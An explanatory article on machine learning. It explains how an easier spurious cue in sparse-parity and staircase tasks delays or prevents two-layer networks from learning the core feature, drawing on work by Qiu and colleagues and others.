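# Sparse-parity tasks with an easier spurious cue: how a shortcut delays learning of the core feature

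## Parity tasks and why neural networks learn them slowly

A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in a set of examples without determining it. For example, if most water birds in a collection of bird photographs appear in front of water, a program can sort most of the pictures correctly by looking at the background. Neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples by adjusting many numerical weights, often pick up such patterns and then do badly on examples where the patterns fail.

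Nobody can say exactly how hard the bird or the background in a photograph is to learn, so several researchers study how this happens with an artificial task that uses strings of bits. The label of each string is the parity, a kind of odd-or-even check, of a hidden group of its bits. This parity is the core feature, and it always predicts the label. Other bits form an easier pattern, the cue, which agrees with the label on most examples but not all. Qiu, Kuang and Goel designed the general version of the task in *Complexity Matters* (2024), and LaBonte and Muthukumar proved theorems about a very simple case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues, networks took longer to learn the core feature when the cue was correlated with the label than when it was uninformative.

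Neural networks learn parities slowly even when the data contain no spurious cue, partly because of the arithmetic of parity and partly because of how networks train.

### Parity and degree

A Boolean input is a string of bits, each of which takes one of two values. Work on this subject usually writes the values as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, because a parity is then a simple product. Choose some of the bits and multiply them: the result is +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. The number of chosen bits is the degree of the parity. A parity of degree 1 is a single bit. A parity of degree 2 is the XOR function of elementary logic ("exclusive or"), which depends only on whether two bits are the same or different. For three bits there are eight possible strings:

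| x1 | x2 | x3 | x1·x2 (degree 2) | x1·x2·x3 (degree 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the last column is the label and all eight strings are equally likely. Then x1 alone does not help predict the label, which is +1 in two of the four rows where x1 is +1 and in two of the four rows where x1 is −1. Adding x2 does not help either, because the two rows that share any given values of x1 and x2 have opposite labels. The product x1·x2 therefore matches the label in four of the eight rows, which is chance accuracy.

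At every degree, knowing only some of a parity's bits doesn't help predict the label. Nine bits of a degree-10 parity predict it no better than none, because the missing bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and the label flips with it. More generally, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) state in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that any two different parities have a correlation of exactly zero over random strings, however many bits they share. A learner that has guessed nine of the ten bits correctly and one wrong therefore scores 50%, the same as a learner that has guessed all ten wrong, so accuracy doesn't show partial progress.

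### Hiding the relevant bits

In the sparse parity problem, each input is a string of n bits and the label is the parity of only k of them. The learner does not know which k. The other bits are random and do not affect the label. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, compare the problem to a light bulb with n switches, k of which work. Flipping any working switch changes the light, whatever the position of the others. The task is to find the working switches from random snapshots of all the switches and the bulb.

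With 50 bits and a parity of degree 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. Each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so after twenty examples the correct triple is the only one left about 98% of the time. A computer could find it by checking every triple, and faster algebraic methods exist when the labels contain no errors.

Gradient-based training works from averages over many examples rather than checking groups of bits one by one. For parity, these averages give no sign that a guess is getting closer until it is exactly right. A classical result in learning theory shows that a method that can only request averages, and receives each one with a constant amount of noise, needs on the order of n to the power k requests to find the k relevant bits among n. That is roughly as many as it would take to try every group.

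### The network and its training

Most of the experiments use a two-layer ReLU network. It has a row of hidden units, and each unit j multiplies the n input bits by its own weights, adds the results together with an offset b, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. (ReLU, for "rectified linear unit", is the name of this cut-off at zero.) The network's output f(x) is a weighted sum of the hidden units:

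f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x + b₂) + ...

The sign of f(x) is the predicted label. The number of hidden units is the width.

Such a network can express a parity. Four hidden units compute XOR in the smallest solution that LaBonte and Muthukumar describe. Two of them produce the absolute value of x1 + x2, and the other two produce the absolute value of x1 − x2. Half the difference between these is +1 when the bits are equal and −1 when they differ. Reaching weights like these from random starting weights is the difficult part.

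The usual measure of training error here is the logistic loss, also known as cross-entropy. For an input x with correct label y, the margin is y·f(x), which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the network is also confident. The loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−margin)), though some papers double it, which only rescales the training. The loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. Training depends on how steeply the loss falls as the margin rises. That slope is 1/2 at a margin of 0 but only about 0.05 at a margin of 3, so examples that the network already gets right with confidence have little further effect on the weights.

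In a gradient step the computer takes a batch of examples, works out for every weight how the average loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (average gradient over the batch)

The number η is the learning rate. When the batches are random, the procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In online training, every batch consists of fresh examples, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise, and the number of examples used is the batch size times the number of steps.

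### The long plateau

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on sparse parity in this way, and the work on cues later adapted their method. They tried strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits, parities of degree 2, 3 and 4, batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, and fifteen main configurations, including ReLU networks. In every combination, for at least one learning rate, SGD found the relevant bits within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of 25 random trials. That is a lenient bar for success, but nearly all trials succeeded when the batches were large enough.

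In nearly all of these networks, accuracy stayed at about 50% for most of the run and then rose quickly to 100%. The time before the rise grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k. If the power were exactly k, going from 10 bits to 30 would multiply the training time by 9 for a parity of degree 2 and by 81 for one of degree 4. This scaling held only for small problems, and Barak and colleagues found that the power itself increased for longer strings.

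The evidence is against the plateau being a blind search, in which the weights wander until they hit the answer by luck. A blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs that began with the same weights but used different random examples also finished at similar times, so the finishing time depended mostly on the starting weights.

The gradient already favors the relevant bits slightly at the first training step. Suppose a hidden unit takes 31 bits as input and all its weights equal 1. It is active when more bits are +1 than −1, so it takes a majority vote. At the start of training the output is near zero, all examples count equally, and the gradient on the weight of bit i is proportional to the average of y·xᵢ over the examples that activate the unit. The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, multiplying by xᵢ cancels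 it and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote correlates with a parity of degree k − 1 for the relevant bits, and of degree k + 1 for the rest. (The rule about proper subsets does not forbid a correlation, because the vote involves all 31 bits.) Majority votes correlate more strongly with parities of low degree, so the relevant bits get a slightly larger gradient. Barak and colleagues call the difference the Fourier gap, after the branch of mathematics that breaks functions of bits into sums of parities.

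The gap is small and shrinks fast with the degree. For the 31-bit majority vote, the standard formula gives average gradients of about 0.072 on relevant bits and 0.0025 on irrelevant ones when the label is a parity of degree 2. At degree 4 the figures are 0.0025 and 0.0003. The number of examples that it takes to tell such a gap from sampling noise grows as the inverse square of the gap, so the degree-4 parity needs about a thousand times as many. (For odd degrees the correlations are zero unless the unit has an offset, which is one practical use of the b in the formula above.)

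The weights on the relevant bits grow gradually from early in training. This growth barely affects accuracy at first, because the output remains almost unrelated to the label until those weights stand out from the others. Learning then speeds up. Barak and colleagues analyzed this process exactly in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together. In that network, the gradient on each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so each one grows faster as the others grow. They proved that for degree 3 and above, on long strings, such a network spends nearly all its training time with an error of at least 49%. Their theorem for ordinary ReLU networks covers only even degrees, one particular set of starting weights and very large batches, whereas their experiments used batches as small as a single example.

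Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, proved that a variant of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient, and ignores very small ones, can learn a degree-k parity from about n^(k−1) examples, down from about n^(k+1) in the earlier theorem. For 50 bits and degree 3, this reduces the requirement from roughly 6 million examples to 2,500, leaving constants and logarithms aside. The n^(k−1) requirement matches the known lower limit for methods of this kind. However, the network's hidden units raise the weighted sum to the power k, so the designer has to know the degree beforehand. The number of examples needed also still grows by a factor of about n with each added degree.

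Spurious local minima do not explain why parities are hard to learn. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that, for one tree-shaped family of networks, no spurious local minimum of the relevant (minimum-norm) type prevents learning the parity of all n bits. Gradient descent still cannot learn the class of all parities in a number of steps polynomial in n.

With a fixed training set, the network may first memorise its examples, reaching perfect training accuracy while still performing at chance on new strings, and learn the parity only much later, a delay called grokking. Sparse parity is a common test for grokking, and Leon (2026) uses it this way in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, shortened the delay by making training move at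 equal speed along all the main directions of the gradient. Online training removes memorisation, so the length of the plateau reflects only how long the network takes to find the relevant bits.

### Earlier tests of simplicity bias

Researchers began using parity to study shortcuts because they wanted a scale of difficulty. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to settle on the simplest pattern that predicts the label. In the first careful tests of it, researchers built the simple and complex patterns by hand. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) used inputs of 50 numbers. In one dataset, a single cut on the first number separated the two classes, while each of the other numbers arranged the classes in five alternating bands, which take four cuts to separate. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the first number was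 scrambled but did not change when all the others were. The networks relied on the one-cut feature even when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and any banded feature would have allowed 100%. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used a task closer to parity, with 32-bit inputs in which half the bits carried an easy feature and the other half carried a feature that required an XOR. It also found that an easy but less reliable feature could suppress a harder and more reliable one.

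Qiu and colleagues object that such datasets are "ad-hoc", which makes it hard to justify any claim about how complex the spurious feature is. The complaint is fair for the image version of the test by Shah and colleagues, which joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck and assumed that the digit was the easier half. It is less fair for the banded numbers, where the number of cuts is a definite measure of complexity. But the number of cuts describes the shape of the solution, not how long a network needs to find it, and the inputs of Hermann and Lampinen offer only two levels of difficulty. With parities, the experimenter can raise the degree one bit at a time and measure how much longer training takes at each step. The cue and the core feature can both be parities that differ only in degree.

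## How the task combines a hard parity with an easier cue

As in the sparse parity problem, each input contains a hidden parity, but some of the bits that would be irrelevant there form an easier pattern, the cue. Qiu and colleagues presented the first version of this dataset at a workshop in 2023. The experimenter can separately set the cue's complexity and how often it agrees with the label.

### Building the dataset

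Each input x is a string of n bits. The positions are divided into three blocks, with c core bits, s cue bits and u irrelevant bits, so n = c + s + u. The core feature, core(x), depends only on the core bits, and the cue, cue(x), depends only on the cue bits. Both functions output +1 or −1. The label is always core(x). The network receives all n bits in a row, with nothing to mark the blocks.

In the main parity example of Qiu and colleagues, the core feature is a parity of degree 10 and the cue is a parity of degree 4. Over uniformly random strings, where every bit is a separate fair coin flip, these two parities agree on exactly half of the strings, so the cue doesn't help predict the label. Qiu and colleagues make it useful by changing how often each string appears. They define two distributions:

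- D_same is uniform over the strings on which cue and core agree.
- D_diff is uniform over the strings on which they disagree.

Each training example comes from D_same, the majority group, with probability λ, and from D_diff, the minority group, with probability 1 − λ. We call λ the agreement rate. With batches of 64 examples, the size Qiu and colleagues use for their Boolean tasks, an agreement rate of 0.9 gives about six minority examples per batch. At a rate of 0.99, more than half of the batches contain no minority examples.

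Only agreement rates between 0.5 and 1 matter. At 0.5 the strings are uniformly random again. A rate p below 0.5 gives the same task as a rate of 1 − p with the cue's sign flipped. At exactly 1 there are no minority examples, so a learner cannot tell the cue from the core feature using the training data.

### The probability of each string

There are 2ⁿ strings, and cue and core agree on half of them. D_same therefore gives each agreeing string a probability of 2/2ⁿ, and D_diff gives each disagreeing string the same. After weighting, an agreeing string has probability 2λ/2ⁿ and a disagreeing string has 2(1 − λ)/2ⁿ. Now write ρ = 2λ − 1. The two probabilities become (1 + ρ)/2ⁿ and (1 − ρ)/2ⁿ. The product cue(x)·core(x) is +1 when the two agree and −1 when they disagree, so a single formula covers both cases:

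P(x) = (1/2ⁿ) · (1 + ρ · cue(x) · core(x))

Every string has its uniform probability, scaled up if the two features agree and down by the same fraction if they disagree. Equivalently, as Qiu and colleagues prove, the training data are a mixture of uniformly random strings, with weight 2(1 − λ), and strings from D_same, with weight 2λ − 1. At λ = 0.9, 20% of the examples are uniformly random, and the features always agree in the other 80%. They also agree by chance in half of the random examples, so they agree in 90% of all examples.

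The formula also gives the correlation of the label with any pattern. The average of a quantity g(x) over the training data equals its average over uniform strings, plus ρ times the uniform average of g(x)·cue(x)·core(x). The label's correlation with the core feature is the average of core(x)·core(x), which is 1 on every string, so this correlation is 1 at every agreement rate. The label's correlation with the cue is the average of g(x) = core(x)·cue(x). This product has a uniform average of 0 and its square is always 1, so the correlation is ρ.

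When both features are parities, the label has zero correlation with every parity of the input bits except those two, so a single bit predicts the label only if it is the whole cue. Taken separately, the core bits and the cue bits each look like fair coin flips. The training inputs differ from random strings only in the dependence between the two blocks.

The cue hardly makes the core parity harder to identify by checking every candidate. Each example rules out about half of the wrong parities, with one exception. At λ = 0.9, each example has only a 10% chance of ruling out the cue's parity. After 38 examples, the chance that the cue's parity still fits all the data is below 2%. The training data therefore contain ample evidence against the cue, and any long delay in learning the core must come from how gradient-based training uses that evidence.

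### The smallest case

A small example has two core bits, x1 and x2, one cue bit, x3, and no irrelevant bits. The label is x1·x2, the agreement rate is 0.9 and ρ is 0.8. Each of the eight strings starts with a probability of 0.125. Multiplying by 1.8 gives 0.225 for the strings on which the cue and label agree, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.025 for the rest.

| x1 | x2 | x3 (cue) | x1·x2 (label) | Group | Probability |
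|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | majority | 0.225 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | minority | 0.025 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | minority | 0.025 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | majority | 0.225 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | minority | 0.025 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | majority | 0.225 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | majority | 0.225 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | minority | 0.025 |

A model that outputs x3 is right on the four majority rows, so it scores 4 × 0.225 = 90% on the training distribution. It scores 50% on balanced data, where all eight strings are equally likely, and 0% on the minority group. A model that outputs x1 scores 50% on the training distribution, because the rows where x1 equals the label have probabilities of 0.225, 0.025, 0.025 and 0.225. A model that outputs x1·x2 scores 100% everywhere.

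The cue-only scores depend only on λ and would be the same for a degree-4 cue and a degree-10 core. In plain sparse parity, the jump from 50% to 100% accuracy shows that the network has found the relevant bits, but with a cue, accuracy on the training distribution can rise to 90% while the network's predictions remain unrelated to the core feature.

### Measuring what a network has learned

For this reason, Qiu and colleagues test networks on uniformly random strings, where cue and core are independent. They take the sign of the network's output as its prediction, and compute two averages:

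C = average of core(x) · prediction(x) (core correlation)

S = average of cue(x) · prediction(x) (cue correlation)

A network that follows only the cue has C = 0 and S = 1. A network that follows only the core feature has C = 1 and S = 0. The two numbers also determine the accuracy on each group. A correct prediction on a majority example matches both the core and the cue, while a correct prediction on a minority example matches the core and contradicts the cue. Working through the averages gives:

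- majority accuracy = (1 + C + S)/2
- minority accuracy = (1 + C − S)/2
- accuracy on the training distribution = (1 + C + ρS)/2

For example, if C and S are both 0.5 and λ is 0.9, the network classifies all majority examples and half of the minority examples correctly, so its accuracy on the training distribution is 95%.

By these relations, the mean accuracy over the two groups is (1 + C)/2, although Qiu and colleagues write that the core correlation C "is exactly the mean group accuracy". Their threshold for having learned the core feature, a core correlation of 0.95, therefore means 97.5% accuracy on balanced data. They also write that the core correlation closely matches the accuracy on the worst group. The two are equal once the majority accuracy has reached 100%, because S is then 1 − C and the minority accuracy is C. They can differ earlier in training, since an untrained network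 that guesses at random has a core correlation of 0 and a minority accuracy of 50%.

Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, C + S can't exceed 1. As a network's predictions match the core feature more closely, their match with the cue has to fall, even if the hidden units that compute the cue haven't changed. Core and cue correlation therefore measure what the output uses, and we need a separate measure to show what the hidden layer contains.

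The decoded correlation measures how well the hidden layer represents a feature, regardless of how the original last layer uses it. The experimenter freezes the hidden layer and replaces the last layer with a new one, fitted on balanced data by logistic regression, a standard method for finding the weighted sum that best separates two classes. One new layer learns to predict core(x), which gives the decoded core correlation, and another learns to predict cue(x), which gives the decoded cue correlation. Because the two fits are separate, both correlations can reach 1 in the same network. Qiu and colleagues compute them at the end of every epoch, which they define as a fixed amount of training, using up to 2,000 strings for fitting and up to 2,000 others for testing. A high decoded core correlation together with a low core correlation means that the hidden layer already represents the core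 feature but the original last layer gives it too little weight. The method can only find a feature that some weighted sum of the hidden units expresses, so a low decoded correlation doesn't rule out partial progress in the weights.

### Parity with parity

Qiu and colleagues vary the cue's difficulty by changing its degree while keeping the string at 20 bits, so a longer cue replaces irrelevant bits. The core parity is then equally hard to learn at λ = 0.5 whatever the cue, and any difference in training time comes from the cue itself. Among 20 bits there are 4,845 possible parities of degree 4 and 184,756 of degree 10. Raising the cue's degree toward the core's narrows this gap, so they can test whether a cue has to be much simpler than the core feature to do harm.

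### Staircase with staircase

Qiu and colleagues also wanted a task that allows more gradual progress than a parity. They took it from work on staircase functions, which add up parities that each have one more bit than the last, such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3. The threshold staircase of degree d is +1 when the sum of its d terms is at least zero and −1 otherwise.

Over random strings, the d terms behave like d independent coin flips, so a threshold staircase is a majority vote among them. In the staircase of degree 3, x1 alone matches the output on 75% of strings. A network can therefore start with x1 and use it to find x1x2, then x1x2x3. As a result, the resources needed to learn a staircase by gradient training grow only polynomially with its degree, whereas for a parity they grow exponentially. Qiu and colleagues argue that staircases are the better model of real data, because learning the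 simple parts of a staircase helps with the complex ones and the training curves look more like those of ordinary datasets.

In the main staircase example, the core feature has degree 14, the cue has degree 7 and λ is 0.9. The easiest part of each is its first bit. By the probability formula, the label's correlation with that bit is about 0.21 for the core feature and 0.25 for the cue (the bit's 0.31 correlation with the cue, times ρ). The cue's starting advantage is small, unlike in the parity pair, where a network has to find a group of four or ten bits to detect any correlation.

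*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reuses the dataset to compare two training algorithms, SGD and Adam. The core feature is a threshold staircase of degree 8, and the cue is a staircase of degree 1, which is a single bit. The other 41 of the 50 bits are irrelevant, and the agreement rate λ is again 0.9. Here the cue is much easier, since the cue bit has a correlation of 0.8 with the label and the first core bit has only 0.27. The strength of the cue differs greatly between the two staircase tasks, even though they use the same agreement rate.

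### XOR with one bit

LaBonte and Muthukumar use the smallest version for their proof, with a two-bit core and a one-bit cue. Their label is −x1·x2, which is +1 when the two bits differ. The minus sign doesn't change the difficulty, because flipping one core bit turns −x1·x2 into x1·x2. The string also contains irrelevant random bits, 97 in their simulations.

LaBonte and Muthukumar write λ for the share of minority examples, so their λ is 1 minus the λ that Qiu and colleagues use. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and a larger value means a weaker spurious correlation, including in their plots. Their λ = 0.1 is an agreement rate of 0.9 and a cue correlation of 0.8, and it gives exactly the probabilities in the eight-row table, apart from the sign of the label. Their main theorem requires the minority share to approach 0, and so the agreement rate to approach 1, as the strings get longer.

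The λ notation can also be confusing. Qiu and colleagues describe λ as the "confounder strength or correlation of the two features", and Vasudeva and colleagues call it the correlation strength, but the correlation in the usual sense is 2λ − 1. For example, λ = 0.6 gives a correlation of only 0.2.

LaBonte and Muthukumar report accuracy on the majority and minority groups instead of core and cue correlation. Their predictor that relies only on the cue gets 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group, which corresponds to C = 0 and S = 1.

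The main versions are as follows, with the share of random strings that have the label +1 in the last column:

| Study | Core feature | Cue | Agreement rate (λ) | Label +1 on random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues, parity | parity of degree 10 | parity of degree 4 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Qiu and colleagues, staircase | staircase of degree 14 | staircase of degree 7 | 0.9 | 60.5% |
| Vasudeva and colleagues | staircase of degree 8 | one bit | 0.9 | 63.7% |
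| LaBonte and Muthukumar | XOR of two bits | one bit | 0.9 (written as 0.1) | 50% |

### Limits of the design

The cue and the core feature never share a bit. If the core feature were x1·x2·x3 and the cue were x1·x2, for example, the two would agree exactly when x3 is +1. An agreement rate of 0.9 would then make x3 equal to +1 on 90% of the training examples, so the core bits would no longer all be fair coin flips. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real features may not be separable in this way. They point to text datasets where the cue is a word such as a negation, which often appears with the label "contradiction" in a task about pairs of sentences. Removing the negation removes the cue but also changes the meaning of the sentence. Results that depend on separate blocks of bits, such as a division of the hidden units into cue neurons and core neurons, may not carry over to such data.

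The label also contains no noise, so a network that has learned the core feature perfectly can't improve its accuracy by using the cue. This justifies calling the cue spurious. Real labels, however, are often ambiguous. If annotators made mistakes and the cue tended to match their recorded labels, the cue would carry information that the core feature lacked, and even an ideal model would use it. This is a realistic worry, since Qiu and colleagues note that human annotators disagree about some of the standard text datasets for studying spurious correlations.

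Qiu and colleagues also require both features to be balanced, meaning that each is +1 on half of all random strings. Every parity is balanced, but a threshold staircase is balanced only if its degree is odd, because a vote with an even number of terms can tie and ties count as +1. Their own degree-14 staircase core is therefore unbalanced, as is the degree-8 core that Vasudeva and colleagues use. The probability formula still holds for these two tasks because it requires only one of the two features to be balanced, and the cues are. But a network that always answers +1 is right on 60.5% of random strings for the degree-14 core, which gives it a core correlation of 0.21 even though it has learned nothing about the input. For the degree-8 core, the correlation is 0.27. These values, rather than zero, are the baselines for interpreting low core correlations on these tasks.

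In a harder staircase task, Qiu and colleagues pair a degree-14 core feature with a degree-10 cue, and neither feature is balanced. Independent features of these degrees agree on about 52.6% of random strings, so an agreement rate of 0.5 no longer means that the cue and the label are unrelated.

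## How much the cue delays learning of the core parity

Qiu and colleagues measured the delay by training the same small network repeatedly on the parity task, varying either the cue's degree or its agreement rate, and counting the epochs until the core correlation reached 0.95. Their baseline was the same task at λ = 0.5.

### The timing experiment

Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden units using online SGD. They used batches of 64, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.5, so each step also includes half of the previous step. One epoch is 10,000 fresh examples, or about 156 steps.

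A core correlation of 0.95 requires at least 95% accuracy on minority examples, so a network that still relies on the cue for a sizable share of strings doesn't count as finished.

The times appear only in a bar chart, so there is no exact figure for the delay in epochs, and the findings concern its direction and rough shape. Each bar in two of the panels is based on 30 runs. The caption doesn't give the number of runs for the other panels.

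### Simpler cues cause longer delays

With the string length fixed at 20 bits, the delay in learning the core parity shrank as the cue's degree rose toward the core's.

Qiu and colleagues describe the relation between the cue's complexity and the training time as "concave U-shaped", meaning an upside-down U. The rising side is just the step from no cue to an easy cue, so the shape doesn't imply that the simplest cues do little harm. The bar at degree 0 is the baseline with no spurious correlation, where training time is short. Training time rises when a simple cue becomes informative and falls again as the cue gets more complex. Degree 0 doesn't stand for an extremely simple cue, because a parity of zero bits is constant and can't predict a balanced label. Since Qiu and colleagues don't name the degree at which the delay peaks, their result is safer to read as a trend across the whole range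 than as a strict ranking of, say, degree 1 against degree 2.

Cues nearly as complex as the core feature also slowed the network substantially. This is the more surprising finding, because the network needs almost as long to find such a cue as to find the core parity, and the core parity is the better predictor. If the result holds, a cue doesn't have to be trivially easy to delay learning.

However, this finding comes from the noisiest part of the data. Qiu and colleagues report that repeated runs differ most when the agreement rate and the cue's degree are both high. If the finishing times in those runs had a standard deviation of half their mean, an average over 30 runs would have a standard error of about 9%. A doubling of the training time would then be easy to detect, but a difference of a few percent between neighboring bars would not.

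Their explanation for the trend is that the network learns simpler cues sooner, and a cue, once learned, weakens the core feature's gradient.

### The agreement rate matters mostly above 0.8

The agreement rate had little effect on training time between 0.5 and about 0.8, but training took markedly more epochs above 0.8. Above 0.9, parity runs were also much slower after what Qiu and colleagues call the phase transition, the point where the core correlation starts to climb suddenly. The delay at high agreement rates therefore seems to include both a later start and a slower climb, which a single count of epochs to 0.95 does not separate.

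Even at 0.99, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly. The next table shows these findings alongside the amount of evidence against the cue that the network receives at each rate.

| Agreement rate (λ) | Cue correlation (ρ) | Minority examples per batch | Minority examples per epoch | Accuracy of a cue-only network in training | Reported effect on core learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
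| 0.5 | 0 | 32 | 5,000 | 50% | baseline |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 12.8 | 2,000 | 80% | little change up to here |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1,000 | 90% | clearly slower, and slower still above this rate |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 100 | 99% | much slower, but the core is still learned |

Some of the bend at λ = 0.8 would appear even if 0.8 were not a critical value, because the share of minority examples falls by a factor of 2.5 between 0.5 and 0.8 and by a factor of 20 between 0.8 and 0.99. If training time simply grew as minority examples became rarer, a plot against λ would still look fairly flat at first and then very steep. Qiu and colleagues do write of a threshold, and they propose a crossover, a correlation at which the cue's initial gradient exceeds the core's. Timing the network at minority shares that halve each time (40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and so on) would help to tell a crossover from an effect of plotting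 against λ.

A cue that is right 80% of the time delays this network's learning of the core parity only slightly, even though a network that used only the cue would beat chance by 30 percentage points. Long delays occur only when the cue has very few exceptions. The 80% figure comes from these particular tasks, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it applies to neural networks in general.

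The result at an agreement rate of 0.99 depends on online training, which keeps supplying new minority examples, though only about 100 per epoch. With long enough training, the network can therefore see as many as it needs. At an agreement rate of exactly 1, longer training would not help because there would be no minority examples.

### What happens during a run

In the main parity example, with a cue of degree 4, a core of degree 10 and an agreement rate of 0.9, both correlations start near zero. Then the cue correlation rises sharply while the core correlation stays near zero, until the network's predictions match the cue completely.

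At this point the network's accuracy on the minority group has fallen from about 50% before training to zero. The logistic loss can fall from 0.69 to about 0.33, the lowest value any model using only the cue can reach at this agreement rate.

The cue thus adds a second plateau, at 90% training accuracy, during which the network can't improve further by using the cue and has not yet learned the core parity. The core correlation then rises and the cue correlation falls.

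At high agreement rates, the decoded cue correlation stays high even after much more training, so the hidden layer still represents the cue when the output mostly follows the core feature. At an agreement rate of around 0.6, it declines as the network learns the core. In both cases, Qiu and colleagues found that learning of the cue levels off at about the time the core correlation overtakes the cue correlation.

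They also found that refitting the last layer on balanced data improved the core correlation most early in training. This suggests that during some of the delay at the output, the hidden layer already holds information about the core feature but the last layer doesn't yet use it well. They report this pattern across their datasets together, so it is unclear how much of the parity delay it accounts for.

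Training accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network has learned the core parity, especially at an agreement rate of 0.99, where learning it adds only one percentage point. Someone watching only training accuracy would see a network at 99% that seemed to have finished learning, and might well stop the run before it learned the core parity.

Averaging across runs can also hide how abruptly the core correlation rises. It jumps in each parity run, but at different times, so the average climbs smoothly. An average core correlation of 0.5 at some epoch may mean that half of the runs have learned the parity and the other half have learned nothing about it. It therefore helps that Qiu and colleagues plot a single run beneath each set of repeated runs.

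### Fixed datasets

In practice, most training reuses a fixed set of examples many times. Qiu and colleagues repeated the parity experiments this way, with 20,000 examples when they varied the cue's degree and 40,000 when they varied the agreement rate. An online run goes through 20,000 examples in two epochs and 40,000 in four.

Many runs now settled at a low core correlation and stayed there, rather than just learning the core feature more slowly. Higher agreement rates significantly worsened the final result. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the cue raises both the number of examples and the number of steps the network needs to learn the core feature.

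The shortage arises from gradient training, since even these fixed datasets contain far more evidence against the cue than a program that checked every parity would need. In online training, the random errors in one batch's gradient tend to cancel against those of later batches, so longer training can make up for a weak signal. When a network trains repeatedly on the same 20,000 examples, the sampling errors repeat too. Extra epochs can't average them away, and they are more likely to hide a signal that the cue has weakened. This plausibly explains why a delay turns into a failure, but Qiu and colleagues did not test it directly.

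The outcome of a fixed-data parity run also depended heavily on the random starting weights. In plain sparse parity with fresh examples, these weights mostly affect how long a run takes, but with a fixed dataset, an unlucky start can keep the network from ever learning the parity. A single fixed-data run is therefore weak evidence of how harmful a cue is, and an average over runs mostly reflects the share that succeeded.

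### Staircases are learned side by side

When the cue and the core feature were both threshold staircases, with degrees 7 and 14 and an agreement rate of 0.9, the network learned them at the same time rather than one after the other as in the parity task. It fitted the terms of each staircase in order, and it learned the early terms of the core feature while it was still learning the cue. There was no stage at which the output matched the cue completely and did not depend on the core.

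The cue still slowed the network's learning, and simpler cues slowed it more. A higher agreement rate led to a higher cue correlation early in training. Qiu and colleagues write in their introduction that the harm is "particularly evident" with two parities of different degree, yet in an appendix they find the effect of simpler cues "more obvious" in staircases. Both remarks can be true if the delays are larger for parities but easier to see for staircases. Staircase runs were nearly identical across repetitions, so even a modest difference between two cues would be visible, while the variation among parity runs could hide it.

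With a fixed dataset of 60,000 examples, the staircase network also learned the core feature less well when the agreement rate was higher. In Qiu and colleagues' hardest staircase task, the cue has degree 10, the core has degree 14 and the agreement rate λ is 0.9. The network's final core correlation on this task was 0.56, which corresponds to 78% accuracy on random strings. A network trained at λ = 0.5, where the cue is not useful, reached 0.76, or 88% accuracy, so the dataset was too small for the network to learn this staircase fully even without a useful cue.

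Refitting the last layer on balanced data raised the core correlation from 0.56 to only 0.62. The cue therefore lowers the core correlation mostly by making the hidden layer represent the core staircase less well. In the online parity task, by contrast, the cue only delays learning, and the network eventually learns the core completely.

The overlap between the learning curves matters for several methods that remove a network's dependence on a cue, because they assume that at some point early in training the network has learned the cue and nothing else. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first network briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as the minority group, and gives them extra weight when training a second network.

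In the parity task this works well, because a network that follows the cue gets exactly the minority examples wrong. Qiu and colleagues compared the guessed and true minority groups using the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both groups divided by the number in at least one. A network that followed only the cue would score 1. At an agreement rate of 0.9, a network that guessed at random would score about 0.09.

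On the hard staircase task, the score stayed below 0.5 at every stopping point tested. The network made mistakes on majority examples because it hadn't finished learning the cue, and it got some minority examples right because it had begun to learn the core. Training a second network with extra weight on the guessed group did not improve worst-group accuracy, which ended at 42%. Networks therefore learn the cue first and the core afterwards when the cue is much easier to find, and it would be a mistake to treat the parity curves as the normal pattern.

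### Replications

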